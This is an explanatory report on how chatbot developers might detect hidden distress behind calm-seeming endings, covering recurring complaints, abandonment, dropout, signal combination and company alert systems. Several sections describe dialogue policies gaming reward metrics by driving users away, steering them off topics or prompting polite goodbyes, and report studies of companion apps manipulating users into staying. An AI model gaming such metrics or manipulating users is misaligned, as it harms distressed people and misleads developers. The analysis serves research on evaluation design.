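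In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had students submit ChatGPT conversations with notes on what they had wanted and whether they got it. Across 194 conversations, those with several turns failed 2.5 times as often as those with one. Ojewale and colleagues therefore treat a long exchange as a possible sign of difficulty rather than engagement. Harder tasks also take more turns, so persistence alone may not explain the gap.

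This is reasonable evidence that people return to unsettled problems, but it applies less well to distress. Someone whose code still doesn't run knows the problem remains and expects the assistant can fix it, whereas a user who felt humiliated at work may decide that another message won't help. The researchers also told students not to submit sensitive conversations, which would have excluded most chats like hers.

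### Matching this week's complaint to last week's

To measure recurrence across sessions, a developer has to know which sessions belong to the same person. Open Up identified users by IP address, phone number or social media account, depending on how they made contact. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one person may connect from home and from school, which makes a returning user look like two one-time users. Two people in a café may also share an IP address. If both write about exam worries, their sessions will look like one person's recurring complaint. Accounts are more reliable, but they don't help if someone raises the same complaint with a different chatbot.

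People do take unresolved problems elsewhere. In *Designed for simplicity, used for complexity*, a study of walk-in clinics, participants said that patients dissatisfied with the depth of their care often went to their regular doctor for the problems that remained. The walk-in clinic might have no record of that visit.

The developer must then decide whether two complaints concern the same problem. Open Up used keywords to sort conversations into 18 topics, including workplace relationships and work pressure. A category such as "work" is too broad because it would match a complaint about a harsh manager with one about fear of redundancy, while "My manager called my report careless" is too narrow because it would miss a later complaint about another insult from the same manager.

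For long histories, a developer could use a topic model to pick out sessions worth comparing. The model finds groups of words that tend to appear together and describes each session as a mixture of those groups, for example 60% work and 30% sleep. A person or a language model could then judge whether the trouble is the same. The mixtures alone wouldn't show this, since someone might describe two unrelated problems at work in much the same words.

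The same problem can also return during discussion of a different topic. *Visualising Conversation Structure across Time* describes a patient who answered "yeah" and "mm" while her doctor explained her blood pressure. She clarified her understanding of it only after the doctor had moved on to headaches. A program that searched her earlier replies for mentions of blood pressure would have found none.

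Even a correct match may be good news. Suppose that the user from the second midnight chat comes back a week later and writes one of these messages:

| Invented message | Same problem? | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "I still can't stop thinking about that meeting." | Yes | Her distress has not eased, or has returned |
| "He did it again, but I asked him to email me his comments, and he agreed." | Yes | She is coping better, although he hasn't changed |
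| "I feel sick every Sunday night." | Possibly | She may be dreading work, or she may have eaten something |
| "My sister isn't speaking to me." | Probably not | She has a new trouble |

A detector that matched topics would be as likely to flag the second message as the first. To tell them apart, it would need to compare what she says about the problem each time. It could do this with the assimilation scale that Basto and colleagues used on Alice's therapy sessions, because a client can move up the scale while discussing the same problem for months, and a single setback wouldn't be evidence of failure.

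Some systems already try to judge whether a user's distress has eased. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Psychology* (Orrù and Mannarini, 2026) reviews one that reassesses a user's well-being at the end of a conversation and adapts its suggestions if nothing has changed. It relies on what the user types, so it might count polite agreement as improvement.

The length of the follow-up also affects the result. If the manager reviews reports once a month, a one-week window would probably miss the next upset. A one-year window would include it, but would also include new troubles that resemble the old one. Xu and colleagues followed every user for 365 days from first contact, so that people who had joined earlier didn't have longer to return. A developer could report results for several windows, as long as each window gives every user the same amount of time.

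### Troubles that come back anyway

A complaint can return because the problem behind it is ongoing. In one of the Australian studies that Pirkis and colleagues summarize, frequent helpline users were more likely to have a chronic disease. Someone with constant back pain may mention it every week to a chatbot that has responded well every time. A widower may write about his wife in March and again on their anniversary, with no sign that the chatbot failed him the first time.

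Relapse is harder to interpret. A person whose depression lifts in spring and returns in autumn could send almost the same message in both seasons. The spring conversation may have helped for a while, or the depression may have lifted on its own. The two messages can't show that the person felt better in between, though a questionnaire from that period could.

A user may also come back because the chatbot asked them to. The walk-in doctors advised follow-up for conditions that develop over time, such as concussion. If a chatbot suggests trying something for a week and then discussing how it went, the user's return is part of the plan. A detector should at least check whether the previous session ended with such an invitation.

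None of these causes rules out suppression. A widower, for example, can be grieving and also have learned to keep his messages short. Recurrence is more worrying when it follows a dismissive reply, and a developer could compare how often complaints return after dismissive and attentive replies. Beach and colleagues' figure for blocking shows why this comparison might be misleading.

### The users who don't come back

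A recurrence rate leaves out everyone who never returned, and nobody knows whether their trouble continued. Statisticians call this kind of missing data censoring, and it can make the worse of two dialogue policies look better. In an invented example, each policy has 100 users who complained about something and ended their first chat calmly.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who return | 80 | 40 |
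| Users who repeat the complaint | 20 | 8 |
| Recurrence among those who return | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |
| Lowest possible recurrence among all users | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Highest possible recurrence among all users | (20 + 20) ÷ 100 = 40% | (8 + 60) ÷ 100 = 68% |

Policy B looks better if the developer counts only the people who return. The lowest figures come from assuming that none of the users who didn't return would have repeated the complaint, and the highest from assuming that all of them would have. Policy B's true figure could be far below or far above policy A's.

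It would not take much to reverse the ranking. Suppose that the same share of missing users, m, would have repeated the complaint under both policies. The number of recurrences per 100 users would then be:

A = 20 + 20m

B = 8 + 60m

The two are equal when m is 0.3, so policy A would be better if more than 30% of the missing users still had the complaint. Among the users who returned, 25% under policy A and 20% under policy B still had it, so policy B would lose its lead if the missing users were only a little worse off. They might equally be better off, since people leave for many reasons, including feeling fine.

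These ranges apply to repeated complaints, not to distress. Under policy A, 60 people returned and didn't mention the problem. The calculation counts all 60 as having no recurrence, but some may have been as upset as before and decided to ask only for help with a spreadsheet.

### Lowering recurrence without helping anyone

If a developer rewards a policy for low recurrence, the policy can get a higher reward by driving users away. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the recurrence rate among returning users, and policies A and B each start with 100 users. Under A, 80 users return and 20 of them repeat their complaint, so A scores 0.75. Under B, 40 return and 8 repeat their complaint, so B scores 0.80, even if the other 60 left because B was useless. Dividing by all 100 users instead widens the gap, to 0.80 for A and 0.92 for B, because every user who leaves for good then counts as a success.

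Helplines have deliberately reduced repeat contact. Pirkis and colleagues' review found two promising strategies for reducing the number or length of calls: limiting them, and assigning the caller a particular worker. It found weaker evidence that callers also became less suicidal. These measures may help callers and would free the line for other people. But a limit on calls reduces calling whether or not callers feel better, so a drop in calls isn't evidence that the limit helped them.

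A policy could also discourage users from raising the subject without driving them away. Beach and colleagues' blocking result suggests how well this might work. If the chatbot is brisk when a user complains about her manager but gives her excellent help with spreadsheets, she may come back every day and never mention him again. She would then count as a returning user with no recurrence, which is the best result the measure allows.

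Renaming the problem would be harder to notice. If the user in the second midnight chat comes to accept that her problem is sleep, she may write the following week, "I'm still not sleeping." A detector comparing "humiliated by manager" with "not sleeping" could miss the connection. The policy could also open the next session by asking, "What's gone a bit better since we spoke?", and her answer would probably look like a progress report.

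The developer might try to fix this by rewarding the policy when people come back, but that could favour a chatbot that leaves people unsettled or dependent on it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found a similar problem within single conversations. Favouring chatbot messages that were likely to get a reply led to more controversial messages, possibly because they provoked users into answering.

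### Memory across chats, and the cost of linking them

When a chatbot remembers earlier sessions, users have less to explain, so their repeated complaints may become shorter or disappear regardless of whether their distress has eased.

Memory also lets the chatbot raise the subject itself. If it asks, "How are things with your manager?" and she answers, "Still awful," the complaint has returned, but she might not have mentioned it unprompted. A detector should record who brought it up. *Visualising Conversation Structure across Time* makes a similar distinction in its plots, using different colours for topics the doctor repeats and topics the patient repeats. A chatbot that asks would uncover more unresolved trouble than one that waits, so a simple count of returning complaints would make it look worse.

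In other ways, memory makes gaming easier. If a policy has a stored record that the user gets upset about the manager, it can steer the conversation away before the user mentions him. If the saved summary records only "has trouble sleeping", every later session starts with the wrong description of the problem, and a detector that uses the summaries will repeat the mistake.

Measuring this requires keeping a linked record of someone's worst moments over months. Xu and colleagues replaced users' identifiers with eight-digit codes and masked other private details, and Lifeline encrypted phone numbers before releasing its data. These precautions help, but a series of conversations about the same manager, sister and illness could identify someone even without a name. Linking sessions could also change what people say. Anonymity was one reason Lifeline's frequent callers were drawn to the service,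 and users who know that a developer is linking their sessions may avoid bringing up the same trouble twice.

Ojewale and colleagues gave students more control by letting them choose which conversations to submit and delete them later. That is fairer, but a recurrence study run the same way would have gaps wherever someone withheld a conversation, and people may be most inclined to withhold the painful ones.

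## What does leaving the conversation tell us?

People leave a chat because they got what they needed, because they gave up, or because something unrelated interrupted them, and the log may look the same in each case. We can infer little about a person's distress from their leaving unless we know why they left. Staying isn't necessarily a good sign either, because some people stay in conversations that make them feel worse.

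Departures are at least easy to collect. Recurrence rates leave out people who never come back, but the log still contains their last sessions.

### Good and bad abandonment

Search engine researchers faced this problem long before chatbot researchers did. They call a query abandoned if the person clicks on nothing and doesn't search again, and they used to treat this as a sign of dissatisfaction. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that someone who searches for the weather in New York may read the forecast on the results page and put the phone away. They called this good abandonment. In bad abandonment, the page doesn't help and the person gives up. The log looks identical in both cases because it records only actions, and the person does nothing after the query.

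The three Google researchers sampled queries that had no click or further search within 24 hours, and judged whether an ideal results page could have met the likely need behind each one. In the United States, they thought this was possible for 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% on computers. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for computers in Japan. They then checked the pages Google had returned. On average, these clearly or possibly answered 70% of the answerable queries on phones and 56% on computers.

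These figures are the researchers' guesses about what strangers wanted. Li and colleagues admit that such guesses can be wrong, and give an example from their own team. One of them searched for "iupui", the initials of a university, while watching it play basketball. The team would normally have assumed that someone making this search wanted to visit the university's website, but he only wanted to know what the letters stood for, and he found the answer on the results page.

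A developer could make a similar check by reading the chatbot's last reply before each user left. If the user had asked for a helpline number and the chatbot gave the right one, her silence is easy to explain. It is much harder to say what reply would have been enough for a user who wrote that she felt humiliated. Even in search, where people mostly want facts, predicting good abandonment is a hard problem, according to *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016).

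### Leaving a counsellor without a goodbye

Text counselling services have a narrower measure, premature departure. *Detecting premature departure in online text-based counseling using logic-based pattern matching* (Xu, Chan and colleagues, 2021) studied users of a Hong Kong service who left before the session had a clear close and without saying they meant to go. Human coders labelled 575 sessions. The team used 80% of these to develop rules that search for patterns in the text, and tested the rules on the other 115.

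The rules got an F-score of 97% on the sessions used to develop them and 92% on the test sessions. For example, if 50 of the 115 test sessions had ended prematurely, a program would score 92% by catching 46 of them and raising four false alarms. The rules agreed well with the coders, though the test was small. But the coders judged whether the user had left without a proper ending, so the score doesn't show whether the rules, or the coders, could tell why the user left.

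The rules classed 43.5% of 34,821 sessions as premature departures. In a survey afterward, people who had left prematurely rated their session as less helpful and less effective at reducing their distress than others did. This is direct evidence that an unannounced exit can be a bad sign. However, only 4.0% of those who left prematurely answered the survey, compared with 15.2% of the others, so about 600 people represent more than 15,000.

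A later study of the same service found a much stronger association, but part of it may come from the method. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Heterogeneity in Sentiment Changes in Text-Based Counseling*, had GPT-4 label each message in 6,207 first sessions as positive, neutral or negative. In 63% of sessions, users' messages became more negative and then recovered, while in 18% they became more negative and stayed that way. People who left prematurely had 9.76 times the odds of being in the worsening group rather than the recovering one, compared with people who completed the session. If one in ten completed sessions were in the worsening group, about half of the sessions that ended prematurely would be.

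Fu and colleagues divided every session into five equal parts, regardless of its length. Suppose a user would have become more upset over 20 messages and then recovered over the next 20. If she leaves after the first 20, all five parts cover the decline, and her session looks like one that was going badly. Expressions of gratitude also counted as positive, so someone who left without the usual thanks would tend to have a lower final score. The worsening group may still contain many people whom the counsellor was failing. Its members were somewhat more likely to report thoughts of suicide or self-harm before the session began.

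The study also excluded 67% of the service's recorded sessions because they had fewer than four exchanges. People left these sessions soonest, and some never said what they wanted.

### What counts as leaving a chatbot?

The counselling definition doesn't work well for chatbots, because most people don't say goodbye to them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched for 60 farewell expressions in three sets of chatbot conversations. They found one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% in each of the other two sets. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A detector that treated every missing goodbye as a warning would flag most chats, especially short ones.

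It would also miss the second midnight chat. The user says she is leaving ("Thanks, going to bed"), so a rater would probably count the session as complete.

A user who goes silent may not have left. *Case study 1* from Shout, a British text support service, quotes a user whose conversation was closed while they were away from their phone for about 20 minutes. They had expected to text on and off, as they would with a friend. A chatbot can wait much longer than a volunteer, so its developer has to choose how long a silence must last to count as leaving. A one-hour limit would count someone who stops to cook dinner as having left.

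### Dropping out of therapy

Therapy researchers don't agree on what counts as dropping out. Some count clients who attend fewer than a minimum number of sessions, some count anyone who doesn't finish the planned treatment, and others count clients who miss appointments without notice. Suppose a client feels better after five of 12 planned sessions and cancels the rest. She has dropped out by the second definition, but not by the third, or by the first if the minimum is four.

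People also leave for different reasons. *Analysis of the Emails From the Dutch Web-Based Intervention "Alcohol de Baas"*, which looked for early signs of dropout in an online alcohol programme, notes that people may quit because they dislike the programme, because they are in crisis, or because it has already helped them. *Therapeutic Alliance and Affordability*, a study of patients starting psychiatric care by video and other remote means, considers cost as well as the relationship with the clinician. The records show the same gap whether a patient has lost faith in her psychiatrist or likes him but can't afford another appointment.

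Dropout is therefore a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. In the study of 35 adolescents mentioned earlier, seven of the 21 who left therapy early had got what they needed. Even a stated reason can be vague, as with the Talkspace clients who just wanted to try someone new. A service can still use dropout to decide whom to follow up, since questionnaires given at the end of treatment will miss people who left early.

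### Why staying proves little

Long conversations can look like success, but people who use a chatbot more aren't necessarily doing better. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it for longer each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less with other people, and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, meaning they felt they needed it and were upset to be without it. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

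We can't conclude that the extra minutes caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to different kinds of conversation, but people chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether users would have been better off without one.

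Longer use wasn't always a bad sign either. People given an expressive, engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes of conversation a day, compared with 4.35 for those who typed. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that the voice group was slightly less lonely and less dependent, although this advantage faded with heavy use. A developer who saw only the minutes couldn't tell whether the voice was good for people.

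In more extreme cases, people stay while a conversation is harming them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel. One person died by suicide while still exchanging messages with the chatbot.

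After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long, on average, as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient also preceded longer conversations. The romantic result mainly shows that romantic messages were more common in long conversations, because the analysis compared messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through. At that point, ten messages remain in a 20-message chat and 100 in a 200-message chat. The analysis can't establish that affection kept people talking, and Moore and colleagues accept that romantic messages could be either a cause or a result of excessive use. Their participants also came forward because something had gone wrong, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often long conversations are harmful.

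### When the chatbot resists a goodbye

There is better evidence that a chatbot can make people stay. De Freitas and colleagues tested six companion apps with 200 conversations each. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, then sent a scripted goodbye. On five of the apps, they classified an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye as emotionally manipulative, for example because they made the user feel guilty for leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

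On some of these apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend may cling to the user because that is his role, so the audit shows what users may encounter but not whether a company intended it.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes, send a goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

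| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Wants to "say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

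Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the last reply, and anger led people to send more messages without staying much longer. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. Just after the chatbot pretended to grab them, one person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

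These people said goodbye because the experiment told them to, and the extra time was usually short. Someone upset might stay much longer, or might close the app at once. But the experiment shows that one sentence from the chatbot can change how engaged a person appears.

### Rewarding people for staying, or for saying thanks

If a developer penalizes a policy whenever a user leaves, the policy can raise its reward by making it harder for users to leave. If the reward were the number of messages a user sends after first trying to say goodbye, then on the averages in the table, a plain goodbye would score 0.23 and a promise of one more thing would score 3.60. Training would favour the promise, even when the user needed to leave.

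Manipulative goodbyes could backfire over a longer period, since in another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues they made people more inclined to stop using an app. A reward covering several months might therefore discourage the worst of these tactics, but it could still encourage milder ones, such as ending every reply with a question.

Rewarding clean endings creates a different problem, because the chatbot can prompt users to give them. Suppose 40 of 100 users normally leave without a word. The chatbot starts adding "I'll let you get some rest. Good night!" whenever a conversation slows down, and 25 of those 40 answer "thanks, night". The rate of premature departure falls from 40% to 15%, although the chatbot has given nobody more help.

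The policy could go further and end conversations before the user can leave. Human helpers sometimes do something similar. Shout examined conversations that users said had ended abruptly and found that some volunteers had used links to apps and websites to close difficult conversations. A few said they would leave the texter to explore the links. If the texter had answered "ok thanks", a rule that checks for a proper ending could have counted the conversation as a success.

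### Asking why

To interpret a departure, we need to know why the user left, and the simplest way to find out is to ask. When a user closes a chat, the app could show one optional question, "Why are you stopping now?" The choices might be "I got what I needed", "This wasn't helping", "I have to go" and "I'd rather not say". The answers would give the developer some idea of how often users go silent because they gave up.

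The app should ask the question outside the conversation. A chatbot that asks, "Before you go, can I ask you one thing?" is using nearly the same words as the most effective hook in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. A trained policy could also learn to phrase the question in a way that invites a favorable answer.

Unhappy users may be the least likely to respond to a survey, as they were in Hong Kong. At the response rates there, people who ended the session properly would give about 83% of the answers, although they accounted for only 56.5% of sessions. If 80% of those respondents said they were helped, but only 50% of the early leavers who responded did, the survey would show that 75% were helped. Weighting each group by its share of sessions would lower this to 67%, but it can't correct for differences between the early leavers who answer and the 96% who don't.

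People can also answer truthfully without revealing much. For example, the user in the second midnight chat could choose "I have to go" because she is going to bed. There could be a second question about whether she still feels bad, but she might hide it there too, as people can on any questionnaire.

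## How far can several weak signals be combined?

Several weak signals can make a useful detector if each adds something the others don't. The five signatures only partly meet that condition, because a single "I guess" can trigger three of them. If few users are hiding distress, most of the people flagged by even a good combination won't be. A developer could still use it to compare two versions of a chatbot.

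### Counting the false alarms

Suppose 1,000 users each have a chat that ends calmly, and 100 of them (10%) are hiding distress. A sign such as short replies appears in 60% of their chats and in 20% of everyone else's. (These numbers are invented.) The sign flags 60 users who are hiding distress and 180 who aren't, so 25% of the 240 flagged users are hiding distress, compared with 10% of all users.

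Suppose a second sign has the same rates as the first and is independent of it, meaning that within each group, users who show one sign are as likely as the rest to show the other. Both signs then appear in the chats of 36 of the 100 distressed users and 36 of the other 900, so a developer who flags only users with both signs is right half of the time. But if the second sign always appears in the same chats as the first, the developer flags the same 240 people as before and is still right 25% of the time.

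The calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × (0.6 ÷ 0.2)

The odds start at 1 to 9 (10%). One independent sign triples them to 1 to 3 (25%), and a second triples them again to 1 to 1 (50%). A redundant sign doesn't change them.

| Rule for flagging a user | Hiding distress and flagged, of 100 | Others flagged, of 900 | Flags that are right | Flags that are right if only 1% hide distress |
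|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 60 | 180 | 25% | 3% |
| Both of two independent signs | 36 | 36 | 50% | 8% |
| Both of two partly overlapping signs | 48 | 108 | 31% | 4% |
| Either of two independent signs | 84 | 324 | 21% | 2% |
| All of five independent signs | 8 | 0.3 | 96% | 71% |

Requiring more signs makes each flag more reliable but misses more people. If 10% of users were hiding distress, flags that required five independent signs would almost always be correct, but they would find only 8 of every 100 users who were hiding it. Nobody knows whether the true rate is closer to 10% or 1%. At 1%, a developer relying on one sign would flag 33 contented users for every user who was hiding distress.

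Systems that look for suicidal thoughts have an even harder task because the signs are so rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If that is right, and a detector caught 99% of those messages while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others, about 5% of the messages it flagged would be real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, and accepts some false positives in order to find enough real cases.

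### Three signs in two words

Brevity, limited disclosure and compliance are likely to overlap because the same message can show all three. "I guess" is short, reveals nothing and goes along with the chatbot, so a detector that counts three signs there is counting one event three times.

Overlap between signals matters most among people who feel fine, since they produce the false alarms. A contented user who is falling asleep, or typing with one hand on a bus, will probably write briefly, reveal little and agree with whatever the chatbot says. If those habits usually occur together in contented users, a second or third sign does little to rule out that a user is fine.

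Topic shifts and recurring complaints depend on different behaviour from the other signals, so they are more likely to add information. They can still share a cause with those signals, as when a bored user changes the subject, shortens her replies and leaves. A recurring complaint also can't be detected until a later chat, so it can't help during the first one.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest combination is a checklist that flags a user who shows, say, three of the five signatures. It needs no training data, only rules that two people would apply in the same way. But the reply "I guess" would score three points by itself, for brevity, thin disclosure and compliance, so a developer should probably count those three as one item. Without a criterion to check the flags against, a developer also has no basis for choosing a threshold of three rather than two or four.

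A trained classifier can learn how much weight to give each sign. If two signs always appear together, it can divide the weight between them instead of counting the same evidence twice. Getting enough labelled examples is difficult. If 1% of calm endings hide distress, a developer would need follow-up questionnaires from 20,000 users to collect 200 cases, and some of those 200 users would hide their distress in the questionnaire too.

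Researchers have begun to collect roughly the right kind of data. For *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), 766 people donated 187,093 conversations and completed a depression questionnaire, and researchers trained a model to predict their scores from their language. *Evaluating Document-Tuned Transformer Representations for Person-level Mental Health Assessment* (2026) uses ten weeks of data from 1,307 people, with questionnaires on depression, anxiety, insomnia, stress and much else. In *Language Markers of Emotion Flexibility Predict Depression and Anxiety Treatment Outcomes* (2026), therapy clients exchanged messages with a clinician and reported their symptoms about every three weeks.

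These questionnaires measure how someone has been feeling lately, so they can't show whether a particular calm ending was sincere. A person with a high depression score may still have resolved the quarrel they were discussing. About half of the 1,307 people reported an earlier diagnosis of depression or anxiety at recruitment. A classifier's flags would be right more often in that group than among ordinary users, for the same reason that the two right-hand columns of the table differ.

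A language-model judge could instead read the whole history and make an overall judgment. A developer could run it without labelled examples but would need them to test whether it works. *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (2025) cites an encouraging result in which GPT-4's ratings of clinical interviews correlated at 0.79 with people's own reports of social anxiety. But clinical interviewers ask people about their difficulties, so their transcripts give a judge much more to rate than conversations with a user who has stopped talking about hers.

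*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested a language-model judge on 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Ash already had a classifier that scanned messages for suicide and self-harm. The team ran the judge four times on every conversation, then asked clinical psychologists to read the ones that only the judge had flagged.

| Sample | Flags needed from the four runs | Conversations reviewed | Confirmed by the psychologists |
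|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from September 2025 | At least one | 276 | 45 (16%) |
| 10,000 from December 2025 | At least three | 68 | 35 (51%) |

Flags under the stricter rule were correct much more often, although part of the difference could come from changes between the two months. The psychologists didn't read the December conversations that the judge had flagged only once or twice, so we can't tell how many real cases the stricter rule missed. Four runs of one judge are also far from independent. Repeating the runs removes some random variation, but an error in how the judge interprets a phrase will probably recur in all four.

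The audit also shows the value of context. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier missed the meaning, but the model holding the conversation interpreted it correctly. However, the psychologists based their judgments on the same transcripts, so anyone who hid suicidal thoughts from Ash would have counted as safe. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

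The fourth method compares a user's current chat with her own past chats. If her messages average 30 words, with a standard deviation of about 10 words between chats, a chat averaging 10 words is two standard deviations below her norm. The method requires several earlier chats, preferably from times when she felt all right. A drop that large would happen by chance in about 2% of chats, so someone who chats once a day would trigger about eight false alarms a year.

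Nobody seems to have tested a combination of these five signatures against an outside measure of hidden distress. The closest results are mixed. Althoff and colleagues' combination of language features predicted better than chance which crisis texters would say they felt better, while Sumida and colleagues' much larger set of features couldn't reliably detect a drop in students' comfort. Adding features evidently can't make up for having too few training cases.

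### One user or two policies

A sign that is too weak to judge one user may still be good enough to compare two dialogue policies. Suppose that 10% of calm endings under policy A hide distress, compared with 20% under policy B. With the same error rates as before, the sign flags 24% of A's users and 28% of B's. A developer who knows those error rates can work backwards:

share hiding distress = (share flagged − 0.2) ÷ (0.6 − 0.2)

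This gives 10% for A and 20% for B, even though most individual flags are wrong. Chance could easily produce a four-point gap with 100 chats under each policy, but very rarely would with 10,000 under each.

If the developer assigns users to the two policies at random, a large difference in hidden distress would be evidence that the replies caused the difference, which a flag on one person can't provide. The developer should also compare how many chats end calmly under each policy, because dismissive replies may produce more calm endings.

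All of this depends on the sign having the same error rates under both policies. Suppose policy B is no worse than A but writes more concisely, and contented users reply more concisely too, so the sign appears in 30% of their chats instead of 20%. If 10% of users are hiding distress, the sign appears in 33% of all chats. The formula then estimates that about a third of B's users are hiding distress, more than three times the true figure. Training a policy to lower its score could also shift the error rates in the policy's favour.

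OpenAI already compares policies over large numbers of conversations. It estimated from recent traffic that an update to GPT-5 cut undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. But this estimate measures the chatbot's replies rather than how users felt, and it can include only conversations that OpenAI recognizes as sensitive. Clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with each other 71–77% of the time, so the standard for judging replies is somewhat uncertain.

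### Who gets flagged by mistake

Error rates can also differ between groups of people. Suppose short, polite replies appear in 20% of chats with contented users writing in their first language, but in 40% of chats with those writing in their second. If 10% of each group are hiding distress and 60% of those people also reply this way, a flag based on these replies is right 25% of the time in the first group and 14% in the second.

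Culture, age and disability could have similar effects. A teenager may answer "k" to everything. A person who types with an eye tracker may keep messages short because each word takes effort. Some autistic people describe strong feelings in flat language. A detector could misclassify any of these people, and it could miss distress in someone whose culture favours long, courteous answers.

Developers have little data for setting separate thresholds for different groups of users. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories came from the United States, Britain and Canada, and the ten-week study analysed only English speakers. Developers would need labelled chats from each group, and would have to ask people about their disabilities or guess from their writing. Comparing users with their own past chats avoids some of these problems, but it works less well for someone whose pain or fatigue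 varies, because she may write less on a bad day without being more upset.

The harm of a wrong flag depends on how it is acted on. If a flag is right 25% of the time, acting on it is worthwhile only if it helps each distressed person more than three times as much as it harms each of the others. Asking "Did I miss something?" might meet that standard. Telling a teenager's parents probably wouldn't, especially if she had turned to the chatbot because she couldn't talk to them. She might also learn which words to avoid, and so hide her distress the next time she feels it.

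### What companies look for now

Companies have built their alerts around suicide and self-harm. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes software that looks for conversations in which a teenager refers, even subtly, to hurting themselves. Staff review each flagged chat, and the company then alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Meta alerts them even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. It is also building a way to contact emergency services about people of any age who seem to be at imminent risk of suicide.

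OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative in advance to receive alerts. If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a short message that leaves out the details of the chat. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not match what the user is going through. Human review should remove some obvious mistakes, but a reviewer who sees only the conversation has no independent evidence of how the user feels.

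OpenAI has also tried to make ChatGPT better at using earlier messages. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, short notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to the next for a limited time. In the company's own tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, its updates improved safe responses by 50%. The announcement gives no starting level, so this could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

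None of these alerts is designed for the user in the second midnight chat. That is reasonable, because her misery about her manager doesn't justify contacting her sister or the police.

### Explicit and subtle cues

Tests generally find that chatbots handle subtle distress less well than explicit distress. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. DeepSeek-R1 dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

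Tests from 2026 suggest that AI models have improved, but unevenly. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. Most would still help with a task such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

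The company mpathic had clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Its co-founder said in Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* that almost all the models had trouble with "more nuanced risk signals". The company's press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), says that models often recognized indirect distress but were less consistent in giving the help a clinician would expect. The two accounts differ on whether the main problem is noticing distress or responding to it.

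*DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, supports the milder account. According to UA.News' *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people in crisis*, which relays a TIME report, the 25 models tested often recognized distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of conversations, and results were worse in long conversations. But nearly all of the benchmark's multi-turn conversations contain exactly three user messages, so they can't show what happens when someone gradually goes quiet. The researchers also found that clinical safety labels for individual turns were unreliable, which makes it less likely that the moment when a user gave up could be labeled reliably.

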